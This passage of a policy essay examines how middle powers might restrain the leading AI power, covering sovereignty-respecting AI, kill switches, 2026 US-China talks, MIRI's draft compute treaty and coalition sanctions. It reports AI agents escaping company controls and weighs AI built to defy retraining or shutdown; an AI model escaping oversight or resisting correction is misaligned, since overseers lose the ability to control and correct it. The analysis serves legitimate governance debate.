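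Laws could also restrain the use of force. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, which would make a broken promise more embarrassing at home. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so the law would need broader wording than a 2014 war powers bill, which covered combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week.

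Foreign inspectors could help catch a breach early. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check on developers and spread the benefits of AI. To police a promise not to dominate other countries, inspectors would have to examine the models the American government used and be sure that it had no others. The leader could keep its most alarming work somewhere else. The Pentagon already hides its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes, some of which it may disclose to only a handful of people in Congress. Inspectors might also pass secrets to their own governments, so a leader that let them in would have a new reason to hide its best research.

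### AI that refuses to subjugate other states

The most ambitious proposal is to bind the leader through the AI itself. Developers write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. Forethought goes further and wants a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States or China crush a middle power, even if its operators ordered it to.

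Forethought's optimistic case is that this would be only a small sacrifice for the United States. It could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself, and it has no great wish to take over other countries. In return, other governments would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and stop threatening nuclear war. Middle powers would become much weaker relative to the United States, but they would be safe however far behind they fell, and their citizens could be very rich in absolute terms and free from American interference.

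On the pessimistic view, a truly binding promise would require the United States to give up an extreme amount of power. It would have to be unable to attack a middle power even if it tried to retrain the AI enforcing the promise, switch it off, build a stronger one, pass new laws or send its army to destroy the data centres. An AI that could defeat all these attempts would permanently hold much of the country's military and political power, and Americans might well refuse to hand it over. Other countries would also find the arrangement nearly impossible to verify. They would have to check how developers trained the AI and also confirm that no group of people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Forethought compares to judging who would win a civil war.

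Forethought thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear moment at which humans lose the ability to take it back. That may be easier politically, but it is worse for a follower that wants a guarantee, because the leader can still change its mind until the transfer is complete, and no one would know for certain when that had happened. After that point, nobody could correct a mistake.

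The mistake could be serious. Patell and Guest note that being able to change an AI's goals is an important protection against accidents, and this device would deliberately remove it. The same technique could lock in bad principles, and even good ones need interpretation. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country, and an AI that respected sovereignty would have to decide whether to accept such a reason.

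A weaker version would be easy to escape. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply train away its refusals, and a model that refuses to attack might still help to build a successor that doesn't. It might also invent materials or robots that the army could use without the model's help. The government can also pressure developers. According to Forethought, the government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its systems should not be used for legal mass surveillance.

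Simpler limits on particular weapons might be more practical. Patell and Guest describe missiles that disable themselves over an adversary's territory. Such a missile only needs data on its own location, whereas one that fires only in self-defence needs a way to verify that its country is really under attack. Forethought suggests that middle powers start by asking to see the specifications of AI systems used in the American government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. It thinks they should press for this constantly, because they will have less influence later.

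Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which could help them coerce as well as cooperate. A government that cannot persuade its AI to break a promise might also be unable to persuade it to drop a threat.

### What exists in late 2026

None of these devices binds the leader yet. Companies have ways to stop their own systems, and OpenAI recently overhauled its emergency response after its agents escaped their controls in July. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can turn off AI, because the strongest systems run on many computers at once.

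| Device | Closest thing that exists | What followers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that others could disable | American companies' ordinary data centres abroad | An agreement on when the host may seize or destroy them |
| Allied kill switches | Shutdown systems that AI companies control themselves | A switch that the leader cannot override |
| Joint ownership | Minority stakes held by foreign state funds | Votes on training and release |
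| Benefit-sharing | Returns for foreign investors | Payments to countries that have not invested, which Washington cannot cancel |
| Foreign inspectors | British government testers who work with developers by agreement | A right of entry, including to government projects |
| AI that respects sovereignty | Model specifications that developers can rewrite | Limits that survive retraining and apply to military systems |

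### Why a leader might agree

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would be in America's own interest, because even a war it won against a major power would be extremely damaging. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. A leader in AI might reason the same way. Suppose it would lose 3 units of value by binding itself and 20 in an attack or embargo. If it thinks a binding promise would reduce the chance of an attack or embargo from 25% to 5%, the promise lowers its expected loss by 4 units and is worth making. If it thinks the chance was only 10% without the promise, the promise lowers its expected loss by just 1 unit and isn't worth making.

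American officials would therefore have to take the threats seriously, and Mazarr found little sign that they do. Forethought expects their response to depend on what they believe about AI. If they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, they will mostly care about sharing costs, recruiting foreign researchers and getting chips first. If they expect superintelligence soon, threats from suppliers and nuclear powers become more believable, but the United States also has more to gain by breaking a promise. Forethought also argues that the threats need not be very credible if the allies ask for little, and its own plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions.

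Intelsat supports the case for polite requests over pressure. No ally forced the United States to share its satellites. It committed itself to an international system before consulting any other country, because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or permit ground stations.

The leader would still worry that the demands would keep growing. Patell and Guest recognise that once the United States could bind itself, other countries might coerce it into promises far less reasonable than respecting their sovereignty. Some promises could also alarm rivals. If the Pentagon announced new restrictions on AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready and speed up its own work.

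A government unsure of winning has the most reason to accept limits that apply to everyone, because they would also protect it if it lost. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will build superintelligence first. American officials who share that view would have a reason to negotiate now, but they will see less need for the protection if their lead grows.

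## Talks, treaties and coalitions to slow the leader

Rivals who distrust each other can still negotiate. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments to make accidental war less likely. In May 1972 they agreed on safety rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. A day later they signed the SALT I agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side.

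Talks about AI can aim to avoid misunderstandings, agree on safety rules or limit development itself. Only the last would necessarily slow the leader. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel and had reached a loose understanding about military AI, but they had not agreed to slow down.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days in late September. Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due by November. China's statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China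 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such a channel could prevent a serious mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government might also prefer not to admit that it had lost control of a system, because that would reveal to its rival what the system could do.

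The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement issued after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

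Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader but much vaguer. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision but has little control over them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on such advice unless governments define which decisions people must make.

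The understanding also does not restrict the race. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States must stay ahead (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He called Chinese models dangerous and American laboratories the best defence against them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

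Trump has openly explained why he won't slow down. In September he said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

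Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were about controlling AI, not slowing its development. He wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China could support both goals and still develop AI as fast as its chips allow.

Trump estimates the American lead at well above the four to nine months that tests suggest. Dario Amodei thinks a longer lead gives more time to slow down, but Trump treats it as a reason to share less. A state that overestimates its lead will also underestimate what it could gain from a deal. Accurate public measurements of the gap might therefore help negotiators, but they could also encourage recklessness in a close race.

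The talks may still be useful if they continue. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I nine years after they agreed to set up their direct line. Both governments said in September that the presidents would also meet at the G20 summit in Florida. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the new emphasis on meetings between officials could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

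### Why a leader might accept a limit

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring most of the benefits people expect from winning the race, at much lower risk. The catastrophes they think a race could cause rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the others. Some could arise long after the first AGI is built. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would do little about most of these dangers, but slower development would leave more time to deal with them all.

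They also describe two arguments against slowing down that a negotiator would have to answer. If AGI can cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay postpones those benefits. Safety researchers may also need very capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so a halt could delay the discoveries that would make it safe to resume development.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. They would let people keep using existing AI, so a halt would give up only future benefits. They doubt that AI can be trusted to solve the safety problem, because early systems may be too weak and stronger ones may be dangerous before anybody knows how to control them. They also think that even a 10% chance of human extinction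 is far more than governments accept from other technologies. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could agree with all this reasoning and still reject a halt lasting decades.

Many Americans seem open to the idea. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the people polled didn't have to give up a lead over China, which Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would require of the United States.

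### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would organise inspections and could adjust the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council might later admit some of them as members. The halt could last for decades.

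The main limits are on how many calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer can use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and only approved methods are allowed | A week to two years |
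| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about three times as much computation as the treaty's upper limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Governments couldn't recall the ones that anybody can download, so the treaty would let people keep using old models but forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

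Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would be the largest group that anyone could run without monitoring. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, or 10²² in a week. Someone cheating with a single unmonitored cluster would therefore need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

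Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Tracking new chips is fairly practical because there are few suppliers, which is also what gives the Netherlands and Taiwan their chokepoints. Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

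Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting the chips with slow cables could prevent large-scale training while allowing ordinary use. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

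The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips, while encouraging work on narrower systems such as those for medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this oversight more feasible than it sounds. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum.

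Middle powers would give up some control over AI development in return for this protection. A French or Japanese developer would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the two superpowers would also decide who could buy chipmaking machines. A country that fears both superintelligence and foreign domination would reduce the first risk by accepting more American and Chinese authority over it.

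### Whether the United States and China would comply

Each superpower would suspect the other of hiding chips. The draft therefore relies heavily on both superpowers' intelligence services, which would receive everything the inspectors found. A country could also request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours of approval.

But that approval requires consensus in the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested such an inspection. A veto would at least make the other side more suspicious, and the draft's consensus rule would be easy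 to change.

Military data centres are a harder problem. The treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, since neither the American nor the Chinese government would want foreign inspectors near its military secrets. Both governments would also have good reason to put a forbidden project there.

Better algorithms could undermine the limits even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if 16 chips now need two years to produce a result, they would need about eight months after one year of progress and less than a month after three years. A single discovery could have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

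The draft proposes a research ban and the power to lower the limits as methods improve. It presents the ban as undesirable but necessary, because inspectors might otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers. The ban would probably work best on large companies. The draft acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea would be much harder to find.

The draft assumed in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. By 2026, however, Rendall and colleagues thought AI was arguably starting to speed up its own development. If they are right, inspectors would also have to check what people asked existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. This need for wider inspections supports the warning by Scher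 and colleagues that delay makes a treaty harder to verify. An essay in Persuasion likewise warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

Some critics expect China to cheat anyway. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while preventing others from enforcing its obligations. This is a good reason to avoid a treaty based on trust. The draft doesn't rely on trust, but its early penalties would be weak against a superpower and its last resort would be dangerous. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, an earlier copy of the enforcement rules, governments would begin, outside emergencies, with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers have a veto. If everything else failed, they could carry out narrow cyber or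 military operations against the offending project.

Enforcement between superpowers would therefore still depend on the threat of sabotage. The treaty would at least set a clearer red line than MAIM does and, unlike MAIM, let inspectors check whether anyone had crossed it. A data centre running a forbidden training job would also be a better reason to act than a rumour about AI research. But the leaders of a nuclear power might hesitate to attack another one, and the draft says that a government that suspected another of running a secret project might abandon the treaty and start a project of its own.

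A country that cheated might also not need long to build superintelligence, because the world's AI chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them could increase that time to a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

To explain why rivals would cooperate, MIRI's *The Coalition* cites past alliances against a common enemy. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. These examples show that hatred does not always prevent cooperation. However, Japanese troops were already in China and Islamic State had already taken cities, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet and many officials doubt that it would be an enemy.

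Negotiations could even speed up AI for a while. If the treaty let countries keep every model they had already trained, each would have a reason to finish its largest one before the treaty took effect. A temporary limit during the talks would help, but it would need much of the same verification as the treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. The channel agreed in September could be an early step, though neither government has described it that way.

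### What happens to countries that refuse to join

The United States could not prevent superintelligence by halting AI development on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Even a small country outside a treaty could attract researchers or host secret work for a government that had signed it.

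To encourage countries to join, MIRI proposes giving members access to shared computing power for approved uses and having richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of non-members' AI services. A country that decided to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it would still face sabotage or attack.

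MIRI compares this with the treatment of North Korea and Iran. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and suffered severe sanctions, while other countries repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, and the world has lived with that so far. But the draft treaty is meant to prevent even one superintelligence, so its enforcement would have to work better than the NPT's.

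A treaty might restrain countries that stay outside it, at least small ones. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but it could not make thousands of advanced AI chips without suppliers in several other countries. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all took part, a country outside the treaty would find it extremely hard to get enough chips. Taiwan, which most countries do not recognise as a state, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

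### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The United States and China may take a long time to agree on such a treaty. The organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers begin without them. They argue that a middle power that cannot win or stop the race alone can otherwise only ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. Such an alliance would not help if the winner lost control of its AI.

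Their agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no signatory would have to impose penalties or provoke a superpower, so signing early would carry relatively little risk. Members would accept limits and inspections similar to MIRI's. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.

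The population requirement is hard to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's economic output but less than a tenth of its people. To meet it, they would need India to join, or several countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Many people in these countries are poor, and their governments may care more about what AI could do for growth than about a danger that no one has seen.

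The pressure on outsiders would increase with the danger of their research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty and impose the penalties together, so the leader could not easily single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Most governments would probably find this hard to accept, since the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack and has no provision on research.

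As the coalition grew, countries would have more to gain by joining and more to lose by staying out. Eventually each superpower would see that it could isolate and badly damage the other by joining first. The last countries outside would then give in too.

China would probably find this offer more attractive than the United States would, because China is behind and a halt would end a race it may be losing. But if China joined first, many Americans would see the coalition as a Chinese attempt to stop American progress, which is how Trump already describes China's aims. Washington might then put more pressure on its allies to leave. The coalition would have a better chance of winning over the United States if it applied the same penalties to Chinese projects from the start and made China accept inspections before receiving any benefits.

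Whether penalties work depends just as much on how far away superintelligence is. Suppose the leader values superintelligence at 20 and loses 3 a year to the coalition's penalties. If superintelligence is ten years away, the leader would lose 30 by continuing, so it should stop. If superintelligence is only three years away, the leader would lose 9 and carry on. An embargo that also slowed the project from three years to seven would raise the loss to 21, which might just be enough to make the leader stop. But chips already installed keep running, so the embargo would have to start well before the leader thought superintelligence was close.

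In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what middle powers would have to do, which he says includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. But he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarised, defying foreigners would be an easy political win at home, and American officials think control over their own AI is too important.

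The United States could also offer members separate deals, a problem any coalition of suppliers faces. One of the proposal's authors has suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, but accepts that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that joined mainly for bargaining power would probably take the first good offer from Washington, while one that thought superintelligence would destroy its country even in the best case would be much harder to buy off.

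### How middle powers have behaved so far

Middle powers have been good at bringing governments and companies together. Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Neither agreement was legally binding. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to investment and wide use of AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025.

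In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of competing for the favour of great powers. They gained an unusually good reason to do so in June, when the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. But the exemptions that several delegations discussed at the G7 summit would have restored their own access without slowing the United States, and could have divided them from countries without exemptions.

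Few proposals for cooperation aim for a halt either. Brookings wants middle powers to make binding promises to buy AI from one another, so that their companies have reliable customers and can attract investment. Canada's plan to help develop an alternative to the big AI companies has a similar purpose. Both plans would give these countries some independence, but would also add to AI development. A government that has just spent billions on its own models may also be less willing to accept a treaty that limits them.

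*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds a fast-growing literature on what middle powers should do, but a gap in research on the rules they have adopted for general-purpose AI. Before demanding a limit from the United States, a coalition would need to know which of its members could already enforce one at home.

So far, middle powers have had some success setting up talks when the superpowers were willing to come, but there is little sign that they would accept large losses to slow the leader. A frightening accident could change that. At present, most of them seem to fear losing access to American AI more than its progress.

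### What non-nuclear states won from nuclear ones

Countries without nuclear weapons have occasionally changed the behaviour of those that have them. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, was a bargain between the two groups. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

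The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) favored the states that already had nuclear weapons. It now has 191 parties and probably kept several countries from building a bomb. But the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s, and it fell sharply only after American and Soviet leaders decided to shrink it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty, but accepted an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties had to decide whether to extend it, which gave the other countries one strong bargaining point because the nuclear states wanted it to become permanent. Before the conference, the nuclear states promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that had renounced them. At the conference, they agreed to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996.

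France and China held their last announced nuclear tests in 1996, and the test-ban treaty opened for signature that September. It has still not taken effect, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The promises not to use nuclear weapons were political statements with exceptions. After 1995 the non-nuclear states had much less to bargain with, because they had already conceded what the nuclear states wanted. Review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

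Middle powers would struggle to repeat this bargain with AI. In the 1960s Sweden, West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, so their promise not to build one was valuable to Washington and Moscow. Most middle powers could not build superintelligence, so they would have to offer chips, machines or help with inspections instead.

The superpowers also had more reason to support the NPT, because it mostly restricted other countries, whereas a halt to superintelligence would restrict the United States and China first. Both would much more readily accept an agreement that only stopped everyone else from catching up. Middle powers should be wary of signing such an agreement unless it also limited the superpowers, or at least expired after a few years, when American and Chinese companies would still need the middle powers' chips and machines.
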